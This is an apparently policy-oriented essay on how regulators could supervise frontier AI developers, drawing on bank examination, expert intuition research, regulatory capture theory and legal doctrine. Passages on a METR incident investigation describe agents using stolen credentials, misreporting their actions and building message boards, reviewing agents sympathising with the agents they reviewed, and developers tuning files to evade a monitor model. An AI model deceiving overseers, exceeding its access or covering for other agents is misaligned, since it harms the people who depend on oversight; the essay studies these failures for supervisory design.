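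METR has argued for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The imagined supervisors had ten anomalies to examine, so a thorough review of even one model could occupy a team for much of a year.

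The New York Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models from the outside, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its staff recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These results are good evidence that skilled outsiders can find weaknesses in a finished model, but weak evidence about effort, because a developer that worked hard on safeguards might fail the same test as one that barely tried.

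### When intuition deserves trust

Much of the imagined examination relied on impressions, such as whether an engineer's account sounded rehearsed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to establish when such impressions are reliable. Kahneman, known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein, known for studying professionals who use it well, such as fire commanders, were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

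They set two conditions. The setting must contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and people must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. They could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

AI supervision may satisfy the first condition. Careful and careless investigations probably leave different traces, such as those in the table, but nobody has tested how reliable those traces are. The second condition is the bigger problem. A nurse soon learns whether a baby was ill, but a supervisor who judges an investigation thorough may never find out whether it was.

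A confident supervisor still needs feedback on whether their judgments are right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews, and felt he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. This is a particular danger with staged records, because someone has written them to fit together, while the records of a real investigation are often messier.

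Skill at one task may also not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors can be expert in "hard" data such as unpaid bills but may do much less well with "soft" signs of fraud. The experts AI authorities have recruited may be similarly uneven. Someone who tries to break a chatbot's safeguards learns within hours whether an approach worked, and can practise thousands of times. That person may be excellent at finding faults in models but only average at judging whether a safety team was honest about those faults.

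In some settings, feedback makes judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands between patients, which gave them the disease. A supervisor's suspicions could also seem to confirm themselves, though less directly. If supervisors examine a distrusted developer more closely, they will find more faults there. A trusted developer will look clean partly because nobody searched, as happened at Davis-Besse. Choosing some examinations at random would help break this pattern.

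### Learning without hundreds of failures

Bank examiners can learn from hundreds of bank failures. An AI supervisor that judged five developers a year would have made only 50 judgments after a decade, and few of those would ever be clearly shown to be right or wrong. AI supervisors therefore need other ways to learn.

Incidents are the most obvious source of evidence. After each one, supervisors could look for earlier anomalies that pointed to it and check how the developer handled them. They could also pool cases across companies, since METR notes that agents from other developers have built improvised message boards too. But studying only incidents would mislead them. Suppose nine out of ten incidents followed an anomaly that engineers had closed in a hurry. That would be damning only if engineers closed harmless anomalies in a hurry much less often. Supervisors would therefore need to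 examine a sample of anomalies that led to nothing, which an accident investigator has little reason to do.

Near misses are more common than serious incidents, but supervisors depend on developers to report them. A developer that expects criticism for every report will send fewer, and the supervisor will lose some of its best training material.

Planted tests avoid this problem because the supervisor knows the right answer. An agency could ask experienced engineers to produce 20 investigation files, half from real work and half staged, and ask its examiners to tell them apart. An examiner who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. An examiner with an 80% chance of judging each file correctly would reach that score about 80% of the time. A few days' work could therefore show which examiners had any skill at this task, whereas banking agencies needed years of loan data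 to establish this about their own examiners. But engineers who stage a file for an exercise may do it differently from a company with a product to protect.

Supervisors could test developers in a similar way. With the consent of a few executives, they could insert a harmless fault into a test model and see whether the safety team noticed and pursued it. Staff would soon suspect that some anomalies were planted. They might then investigate more carefully in general, or pursue only anomalies that resembled those planted before.

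Some of the nurses' skill could be taught. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases, identified the signs they had noticed, and turned these into a training programme. A new AI agency could question engineers who had caught serious faults early and teach its examiners what had made those engineers suspicious.

Another technique doesn't require knowing the right answers. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests. He then built a formula for each clinician, using only how that clinician had weighed the test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time, which people don't do. An AI supervisor could build formulas from its examiners' past verdicts in the same way, without knowing which developers had really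 been careful. This would reduce the kind of disagreement found among bank examiners, but it would preserve any bias the examiners shared, and a developer that discovered the formula could tailor its paperwork to it.

### Experienced supervisors and unfamiliar technology

Bank supervisors have the investigative habits a new agency would lack, but they have struggled to define good practice for the newest AI. On April 17, 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, code and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving". They also said they would not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance and planned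 to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The decision did not exempt AI from supervision. By June, examiners were asking about it in routine examinations, including whether banks could shut a system down and who had the authority to do so, according to *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story in The Daily Record. Its anonymous sources said AI was advancing much faster than regulators normally learn and write rules. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions examiners could ask and documents they could request.

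In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The framework advises examiners to look at the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework asks examiners to use their judgment and sets no expectations for banks.

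This sequence gives some support to the argument that judgment can adapt faster than rules, because examiners began asking questions months before they had a framework. But asking a bank whether it has an off switch is much easier than deciding whether a developer understands why its model misbehaved. The bank regulators also assess mainly how banks use AI, rather than how developers train it. An AI supervisor that recruited bank examiners would gain people who know how to question managers and follow up on evasive answers, but it would still need engineers to work with them.

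### Staff and pay

Britain has the strongest technical team for this work among the authorities considered here. Its AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. A staff of 100 would provide about 17 people for each of six leading developers, within the range of the New York Fed's teams for the largest banks. But the institute's staff also research cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion. They could not carry out the imagined examination anyway, because they have no regulatory power and developers don't tell them how they train their models.

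The British government has backed the institute with £360 million (about $480 million). In October 2026 it announced another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive only about $10 million this year. The British funding presumably covers several years, but even the original £360 million spread over ten years would be nearly five times as much per year.

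The EU AI Office has 36 model evaluators, about one for each company that received its first requests for information. If they concentrated on six developers, each developer would have six evaluators, fewer than the New York Fed's smallest team has.

Pay makes these teams hard to enlarge. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists most salary offers at £65,000 to £145,000, plus a pension contribution of about £21,600 at the top salary. These are good salaries for the British civil service, but The New York Times reports that many employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay. A short stay could affect examiners' independence, and it gives them little time to learn from their mistakes.

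There are other obstacles besides money. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures, and slow security clearances that can stop experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. The institute's advertisement says applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. A country with few frontier developers of its own may find many of the best candidates abroad.

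### AI tools for examiners

AI models could make up for some of the shortage of staff, and reviews on this scale already depend on them. Many of METR's 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. If the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. METR instead used AI agents to search them, and thought the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without the agents.

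The agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR's researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which often did not highlight the most important findings. METR had to trust much of this work without checking it, and expects that some errors remain.

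More worryingly, the reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent involved in the attack had used stolen credentials and described its actions misleadingly. The reviewing agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the action. A human examiner can similarly come to sympathize with a company, but an agency can replace that examiner. If the agency uses the same model for every review, every review may have the same bias.

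METR also depended on the company it was investigating. Its reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR saw no sign that the model's analysis was deceptive, but was not confident that it would have noticed. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing credits, raised the limit on how fast METR could use the model, and turned off safety filters that had blocked some of the work. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation without refusing any request. An agency that had to pay for the computing itself would find it expensive, since the credits METR used in six days were worth about 4% of what the US center will receive this year.

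A supervisor could reduce this dependence by using a competitor's model, or an openly available one run on its own computers. But the competitor might have an interest in the result, and an open model would probably be less capable. Models from different developers may also miss the same problems, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had worked separately. An agency could also test the models by hiding known faults in a set of logs, counting how many each model found, and repeating the test whenever a developer updated its model.

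A developer that knew which model its supervisor relied on could run that model on its own files and revise them until the model flagged nothing, before submitting them. To limit this, the supervisor could keep its instructions to the model secret and have people read some files in full, chosen at random after the developer has submitted everything.

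## How far would capture distort an AI supervisor's judgment?

An examiner who can tell a real investigation from a staged one may still approve the staged one. The examiner may hope for a job at the developer, may have come to think about safety the way its engineers do, or may answer to a minister who wants the model released. Each of these can lead to capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public.

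Material capture works through rewards, which need not be illegal. Laffont and Tirole (1988) write in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that bribes are possible but uncommon, and that the prospect of future jobs is a more pervasive influence. Firms can also offer friendship, or refrain from criticizing an agency in public.

Cultural capture can happen without any reward to officials. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that officials absorb the outlook of the people they deal with, and may sincerely believe that what suits the industry suits the public. Pressure can also come from the politicians who control the agency. A company can lobby them, but a government that wants a strong national AI industry may protect its developers without being lobbied.

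### The price of a favourable verdict

In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) explains why a supervisor's report can become worthless. A supervisor checks a sample of a worker's output and tells the employer how many pieces are faulty. A supervisor on a flat salary has no reason to lie unless the worker offers a private deal. But if the report determines the worker's pay, the two can agree to understate the faults and share the gain. Hiring the supervisor is then pointless if the employer has no other evidence of quality. Later evidence would help, because the employer could tie the supervisor's pay to it. Loan defaults provide such evidence in banking, but AI supervision would rarely produce any.

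Laffont and Tirole make a more hopeful assumption, that an official can hide evidence but not forge it. In their model, a firm knows whether its costs are low, and an agency sometimes finds proof. If Congress saw the proof, the firm would lose an excess profit Φ, so the firm will pay the agency to stay silent. Secret favours are risky and inefficient, so giving the official a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ). The firm can therefore offer at most

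Φ/(1 + λ)

and Congress must reward an honest report by at least that much.

Suppose that a developer would save $20 million by hiding a careless investigation and avoiding a delay, and that giving the examiner $1 of benefit costs the developer $4. The developer can offer benefits worth up to $5 million to the examiner, far more than any civil service would pay for an unfavourable report. If honesty is worth only $200,000 to the examiner, perhaps through a better chance of promotion, the developer can outbid that reward unless it stands to save less than $800,000. If favours become easier to deliver and cost only $2 per $1 of benefit, that limit falls to $400,000.

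In the model, Congress's best response is to reduce the stake, so that less depends on the official's report. The easier collusion becomes, the less discretion the official should have. This does not necessarily rule out supervision of frontier developers, although even a short delay could cost them far more than $800,000, because λ also covers an official's reluctance to betray the public, and for many people no offer would be large enough. The theory is better read as a warning about how much pressure a valuable verdict creates than as a forecast that officials will give in.

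### Rewarding work that outsiders cannot check

When safety effort cannot be measured, it is harder to defend the assumption that officials cannot forge evidence. An examiner who wants to help a developer can report a good impression of its safety team, and nobody can prove the impression was false.

The theory of capture therefore conflicts with the multitask argument. A regulator should attach a large reward (d in the earlier example) to the supervisor's judgment to encourage unmeasured effort, but a small one to prevent collusion. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, describes both problems. Agencies should avoid strong formal incentives for their staff because many of their goals can't be measured. But officials with weak incentives are easier to capture, so governments restrict them with rules. In procurement, for instance, governments fear favouritism, so they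 put price ahead of quality, which is harder to verify. An AI regulator worried about capture would similarly tend to return to test scores.

The multitask example gives a rough idea of how much capture would weaken the incentive for effort. Suppose the rewards on the metric and on the supervisor's judgment are both 1, and there is some chance that the supervisor will approve whatever the developer does. The developer can't influence an automatic approval, so the reward on judgment encourages effort only through the chance of an honest verdict.

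| Chance of automatic approval | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The loss in joint value rises with the square of the chance of capture, so a small chance of capture does little damage. Supervision remains better than the best policy without a supervisor, which has a joint value of 2.17, until about 87% of approvals are automatic. A regulator that knew how often its supervisors were captured could increase joint value by also weakening the metric. If the chance of capture were 50%, it should cut the metric's reward to 0.75, which would raise the joint value to 2.54.

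These figures are probably too reassuring. The example leaves out the money and attention a developer would spend on winning over its supervisor. It also treats capture as random, but a developer would try hardest to influence the verdicts that matter most. A false approval may also itself do harm if customers and politicians rely on it.

Tirole's 1985 paper suggests limiting leniency without abandoning judgment by giving the supervisor a fixed total reward to divide among the people supervised. An AI agency could allow its examiners only a set amount of relief each year, so they could not be lenient with everyone. They could still favour one developer, and if all the developers did excellent work, some would go without relief they had earned.

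*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) finds that giving middle managers more power can prevent them from colluding with workers, provided that collusion reduces the organization's total gains and the parties have private information. The result may not apply to AI supervision, because an AI developer and its examiner may gain from collusion while harming outsiders.

### Do bank examiners go easy to win jobs?

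If banks reward lenient examiners with jobs, examiners should be less likely to move to industry when their agencies are being strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this with about 34,000 careers reconstructed from profiles on a professional networking site. They compared job moves between 1988 and 2013 with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, that each federal agency took in each state.

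More staff left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if officials traded leniency for jobs. At those times, even more people joined the agencies than left. The researchers suggest an alternative they call regulatory schooling, in which people join an agency to learn complicated rules, then sell that knowledge to industry. On this view, officials who want good jobs have a reason to be strict, or to make the rules more complicated than they need to be.

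The study also cites earlier work in which state regulators who gave banks harsher grades had higher turnover into private jobs. Together, these results count against the simplest form of the revolving-door theory. But Lucca and colleagues call their own test naive. They measured how strict an agency was in a state, not how strict each departing examiner was, so a few lenient examiners could have won the best jobs without affecting the totals. Banks may also hire more former officials during a crackdown because they need help dealing with it.

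The retention figures are more straightforward, because they show agencies losing their best-educated staff sooner whether or not the prospect of leaving had affected anyone's judgment. The median stay was six years, and staff with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

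### Deference at the New York Fed

Cultural capture is harder to test because it involves no job offers that researchers could count. Kwak describes how US bank regulators relaxed one restriction after another before the 2008 crisis, but hesitates to call this capture in the strict sense. A bad outcome does not prove that a policy was unreasonable when officials chose it, and there were plausible arguments for deregulation. Kwak says in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of writing about cultural capture was distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. An AI supervisor who approves a risky model may likewise be captured, or may honestly think that the benefits outweigh the danger.

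In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, hired David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim's team expected the report to stay confidential and was fully candid, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). Many interviewees thought supervisors had been too deferential. Muckraker Farm's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a repost of a ProPublica investigation, adds that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors and that one supervisor reported noticing capture within three weeks of starting.

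Beim's report put only part of the blame on banks' influence. Some staff attributed the deference to examiners' lack of seniority and training, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Examiners also found it demoralizing when banks complained about them and senior managers gave them too little support. These are opinions given after a disaster, and they cannot show how much better a more confrontational team would have done. But an agency could have fixed poor training and weak management support without changing anyone's loyalties.

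Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as a specialist examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded meetings with colleagues. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest and later alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. It denied the allegation and said it had dismissed her over her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014.

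One disputed case can't show how often managers soften examiners' findings, though it resembles the Millstone case, in which managers overruled a nuclear inspector. Most protections against capture concern the examiner who visits the firm, but a developer can gain as much by persuading the examiner's manager.

### Discretion in government purchasing

Researchers can study the abuse of discretion more directly in procurement, where they can compare prices. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Officers who were given more freedom from the monitors who normally approved their purchases paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, so the officials meant to prevent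 abuse were partly responsible for the high prices.

Decarolis, Fisman, Pinotti and colleagues (2020) found more mixed results in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*. They matched Italian public works contracts with a confidential database of firms and officials investigated for corruption. Discretion in general had little to do with whether suspect firms won contracts. But officials under investigation more often chose the procedures easiest to abuse, such as inviting fewer bidders than the rules required.

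The Italian result suggests restricting particular uses of discretion instead of discretion as a whole. An AI agency might let examiners ask for whatever they liked but require a second signature to close a serious finding. The comparison is limited because an examiner who overpraises a safety team runs much less risk of exposure than a purchasing officer who abuses discretion, since a government can check what it paid for a chair.

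### An industry with few firms and high pay

Wills warns that the risk of deference is especially high when firms can pay much more than the government. Few industries fit that description better than frontier AI. Some staff of Britain's AI Security Institute took large pay cuts to work there, which suggests that money is not their main motive, but also that they could return to higher pay. New recruits may also still own shares in a former employer.

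AI examiners also have few employers to choose from. One who offends three developers may have offended half the field, while a bank examiner who offends one bank can apply to hundreds of others. Experts in testing frontier models often know one another from earlier jobs. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of today's federal testing centre, later joined Anthropic, and the institute's first head of AI safety had worked at OpenAI. Such moves make it likely that an examiner will sometimes have to criticize a friend, but they aren't evidence of bias, and a government that refused to hire from developers would lose much of the available expertise.

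Examiners from this community may be friends with developers and also share their assumptions. They may agree, for example, that a certain kind of anomaly is usually harmless, or that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence the others. Some of these beliefs may be correct, but there is a danger that nobody on the team will think to question them.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of AI companies' influence, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, nine mentioned control over information, and seven described cultural capture through the companies' status. The interviews were about policymaking, since the United States had no AI supervisor to study, and they record what experts believed rather than how far companies succeeded.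 Control over information would probably matter even more in supervision, because an examiner starts from what the developer provides.

Governments that want their own companies to succeed add political pressure. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral, which a former French digital minister was advising. In the United States, the president can now probably dismiss the head of any new AI agency for holding up a favoured company's model.

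Campaigners for AI safety will push in the other direction, but the two pressures may not cancel out. Laffont and Tirole show that interest groups with different aims can both gain from keeping a legislature uninformed, so their influence adds up. If an examiner found that safety staff had neglected a serious anomaly, a developer and a government eager for a national champion would both gain from keeping the legislature uninformed about it.

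### What rotation costs

The most familiar protection against capture is to rotate examiners before they grow too close to a firm, as the New York Fed and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do. But GAO, Congress's audit agency, has repeatedly raised concerns that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation doesn't require its case managers to rotate, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

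Tirole's 1985 paper provides the reasoning. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so it depends on the parties' future dealings, just as an honest informal promise does. Suppose an examiner would need favours worth at least 4 to accept the risk of going easy on a developer, and the developer offers favours worth 3 a year for as long as the examiner stays. At a discount factor of 0.95, those favours are worth about 13 to an examiner with five years left but only 2.85 to one with a single year left, who would refuse the deal.

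The same figures apply to an honest examiner whose promise of relief costs 4 to keep and earns cooperation worth 3 a year. In the examiner's last year, the developer has no reason to trust that promise either. If both sides know when the examiner will move, trust can fail in earlier years too, as it does before an election. Any rotation that weakens corrupt relationships also weakens the honest ones that reward unmeasured effort.

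Shorter postings also reduce how much examiners know. An examiner who needs a year to understand a developer spends a fifth of a five-year posting learning, but half of a two-year posting. In 1997, Beim had advised the New York Fed to monitor banks continuously and learn more about their businesses. Twelve years later, his team found that supervisors were too deferential to those banks. The closer contact may not have caused the deference, but an agency that wants the knowledge has to accept some risk of capture. Working off site reduces that risk, but Beyhaghi and colleagues' results suggest that it may also reduce the knowledge.

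An agency can reduce this conflict by making promises in its own name. An examiner can record that a developer investigated an anomaly well and has earned faster approval, and a successor can honour the note. A corrupt understanding can't be passed on this way, because nobody can put it in the file. Moving only one or two members of a team each year also preserves some of what the team knows. The record will still omit some of the examiner's soft information.

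Rotating examiners may protect less against capture in AI than in banking. An examiner who moves from one AI developer to another meets the same kind of people, who share the same assumptions and can offer the same jobs. The move also worries developers, because the examiner arrives knowing a competitor's secrets. A period in research or at a different safety regulator might do more to give an examiner a fresh outlook.

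Changes of leadership at an agency limit how long a captured leader's favours can last, but they also weaken honest promises. Tirole used this argument in 1993 to explain why governments often restrict long-term contracts with firms. Firms invest less when a later government may change the terms, but that government can also undo a corrupt deal.

### Waiting before joining industry

US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking pay from a bank they supervised. PBS reports that Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has called for a lifetime ban.

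A short wait before examiners can join an AI company does little when the pay gap is large. If a company would pay an examiner $1 million a year more than the government for five years, losing the first year still leaves $4 million. A lifetime ban would remove the temptation, but few experts would accept it for a government salary. Even two years is a long time in AI because an expert's knowledge goes out of date quickly. The agency could pay departing examiners during the wait, which would make a longer wait fairer and cost little for a team of this size.

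*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) presents a model in which firms may prefer offering officials future jobs to bribing them, because hiring is public and shows current officials that the firm rewards leniency. In the model, it is usually better to make an official's freedom to join a firm depend on the official's report than to ban all such moves. Under such a rule, an examiner who had criticized an AI developer might be allowed to join it at once, while one who had approved its work would have to wait. But an examiner planning to leave would then have a reason to find fault, and if the safety work couldn't be measured, nobody could easily tell whether the criticism was sincere.

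### Comparisons, second opinions and overlapping agencies

Reviews across several firms can expose a team that has become too lenient with the firm it supervises. They don't require examiners to spend long away from that firm, so examiners keep more of their knowledge of it than they would under rotation. With about six frontier developers, though, a comparison shows only which of them does worst, and a problem they all neglect will look like normal practice.

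A second examiner can judge the same evidence without seeing the first verdict. Suppose an agency re-examines a random 10% of its files, and the second examiner recognizes a dishonest verdict half the time. Each dishonest verdict then has a 5% chance of exposure, and an examiner who gives 20 dishonest verdicts has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. Choosing the second examiner after the first verdict makes it hard for a developer to know whom to court. Wills also suggests, in the longer article, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the team's view.

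A second opinion from a manager can have the opposite effect, as Segarra's allegation and the Millstone case suggest. The examiner's original judgment should therefore stay on the record, and anyone who overrules it should give written reasons. An inspector general or a legislative committee could read both in confidence. This would also discourage ministers from quietly ordering an approval, although a determined government could still replace the agency's head.

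Dividing supervision between agencies makes it harder for a company to influence every verdict. Tirole argued in 1993 that officials with deliberately different goals can control a firm better than a single authority with a balanced mission. An AI developer might face one agency responsible for innovation and another responsible only for safety. Foreign authorities could also help, since Britain and the EU have little reason to protect an American company, though they may have a reason to be harsh on it.

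Overlap becomes dangerous when firms can choose their regulator. Kwak reports that the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the institutions it oversaw and seemed to attract them by promising lax regulation. Agencies with overlapping duties should therefore all have authority over the same developers, even though developers would then receive duplicate requests and occasionally contradictory advice.

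### Publishing what supervisors do

An agency can publish figures about its own work without revealing developers' secrets. It could report how many serious findings it made and closed, how often second examiners disagreed, how often managers overruled staff, and which companies hired its former employees. If findings fell as more examiners left for industry, outsiders could ask why.

With only six developers, even a total can identify the company behind it, so publishing such figures reveals more than it would in banking. An agency could delay publication by a year or two, or give the details only to a legislative committee. Publication could also distort the figures, because supervisors who expect criticism for having few findings may record more trivial ones, and those who expect criticism for disagreement may copy one another's verdicts. Publishing the results of random second examinations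 carries less of this risk if the agency hides the first verdict from the second examiner.

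## Can supervisory discretion be reconciled with legal certainty?

An honest supervisor can still be unpredictable. Suppose an examiner tells a developer to reopen its investigation of a strange test result, and delays its next release by two months. The developer broke no published rule, and nobody had told it how thorough an investigation had to be. It may reasonably ask how it could have known that its work wasn't good enough, and how it could convince a judge that it was.

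### Notice and proof

US law limits such surprises through the doctrine of fair notice, which bars the government from punishing conduct unless people could tell in advance that the law forbade it. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency had fined the company $25,000 based on the agency's interpretation of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals. A federal appeals court found the interpretation permissible but threw out the fine because the company could not have worked out that reading from the rule.

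EU law has a broader principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how authorities will apply them. Courts in both systems tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice. The AI Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity is therefore unlikely to be invalid just because it is broad.

Broad requirements become more predictable as officials and courts apply them in public. For safety effort that cannot be measured, this happens slowly, if at all, because supervisory files are confidential and the evidence is hard to verify. A decision about one anomaly may also do little to help other developers predict how the next will be judged.

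Proof is the harder problem, because a court cannot verify this kind of effort. If judges insist on proof, the supervisor will lose, or drop the matter expecting to lose, and the reward from judgment (d in the multitask example) will fall towards zero. If judges accept the supervisor's view without proof, the reward remains, but the developer has no protection against an official who is mistaken or spiteful.

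### When a vague standard is cheaper

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained when vague laws are preferable to precise ones. Lawmakers give a rule, such as a speed limit, its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive safely", gets most of its content afterwards, when an official or judge applies it. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem first. Standards cost more to use, both for officials and for firms trying to guess what officials will decide. Rules therefore suit common, repetitive conduct, and standards suit rare, varied conduct.

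Suppose a rule on investigating anomalies costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. The rule is cheaper overall if it is applied more than 20 times. But if new models make both obsolete after 10 uses, the rule costs 110 and the standard only 70. Frontier AI has few developers, unusual anomalies and rapid change, so standards seem to suit it better on cost.

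Kaplow also pointed out that firms may not bother to find out what a standard requires, or may guess wrong. An uncertain developer might spend its money on paperwork that would impress any examiner. The calculation assumes that an official can tell afterwards whether the conduct was appropriate. If nobody can, there is less to gain from waiting until then to decide what the standard requires.

### From Horne to the examiner's expertise

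US banking has relied on a standard of this kind for decades. Agencies can act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase Congress has never defined. In the nineteenth century, as Tarullo recounts, the OCC could close a national bank that had broken the National Banking Act, but this was often too drastic. If a bank was imprudent without breaking the Act, the OCC could demand a change but could not legally enforce it. Congress gave the agencies power to issue cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and to impose fines in 1978. These milder penalties let agencies act on the phrase more often, which made its meaning more important.

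The best-known definition comes from John Horne, who chaired the federal board for savings institutions and presented it to Congress in 1966. It requires that the conduct be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that its possible consequences, if it continues, include abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. The Federal Register (2026) reproduces the definition in full.

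Courts gave examiners considerable freedom under this definition. In *Groos National Bank* (1978), a federal appeals court wrote that Congress had meant to leave the "progressive definition and eradication" of unsafe or unsound practices to the agencies' expertise. Three years later, in *Gulf Federal*, the same court set a limit. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board had intervened over the fairness of a savings association's contracts, arguing that the public might lose confidence in the association. The court rejected this argument because it would lead to "open-ended supervision".

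In 1983 the court also overturned an order for a small Texas bank to hold more capital, because the evidence did not show that its existing level was unsafe. Congress responded the same year by letting the agencies set minimum capital levels and, at their discretion, treat a shortfall as an unsafe practice. A legislature drafting an AI law could likewise settle the problem of proof by stating plainly that the decision belongs to the supervisor.

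### After *Chevron*

Under *Chevron* (1984), US courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still give weight to an agency's experience.

The effect on bank supervision is probably smaller than it sounds. *Groos* was decided before *Chevron*, so it did not rely on it. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to defer to one agency's reading of this part of the law, because several agencies share responsibility for it. The statute also lets an agency issue an order when, "in the opinion of" the agency, a bank is acting unsafely, and *Loper Bright* recognized that Congress can delegate decisions to agencies. A judge would therefore decide what "unsafe or unsound" means, but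 would probably still give examiners some latitude over whether a particular bank's lending was imprudent. The effect is also limited because most disputes never reach a judge.

An AI supervisor would start without this body of case law. If Congress merely banned "unsafe" development, courts would decide what the word meant, perhaps years later and without much technical knowledge. A statute that authorized the supervisor to decide whether an investigation was adequate would be safer, though developers would have more reason to oppose it.

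### The 2026 rule

On November 2, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began applying their own definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. Together they supervise nearly 3,700 institutions. The Federal Reserve is not part of the rule. The table compares the new tests with Horne's. The tests in the first three rows also require conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudence.

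| Category | How probable the harm must be | Harm that counts | Must the bank respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne's definition (1966) | Possible | Abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the insurance funds | Yes, if the agency issues an order |
| Unsafe or unsound practice (2026) | Likely, unless it has already happened | Material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Yes, if the agency issues an order |
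| Matter requiring attention (2026) | Reasonably expected under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, unless it has already happened | The same | Yes |
| Supervisory observation (2026) | No minimum | Any weakness in policies, practices, condition or operations | No |

Examiners can also issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for an actual violation of banking law. The agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated breaches or self-dealing by insiders.

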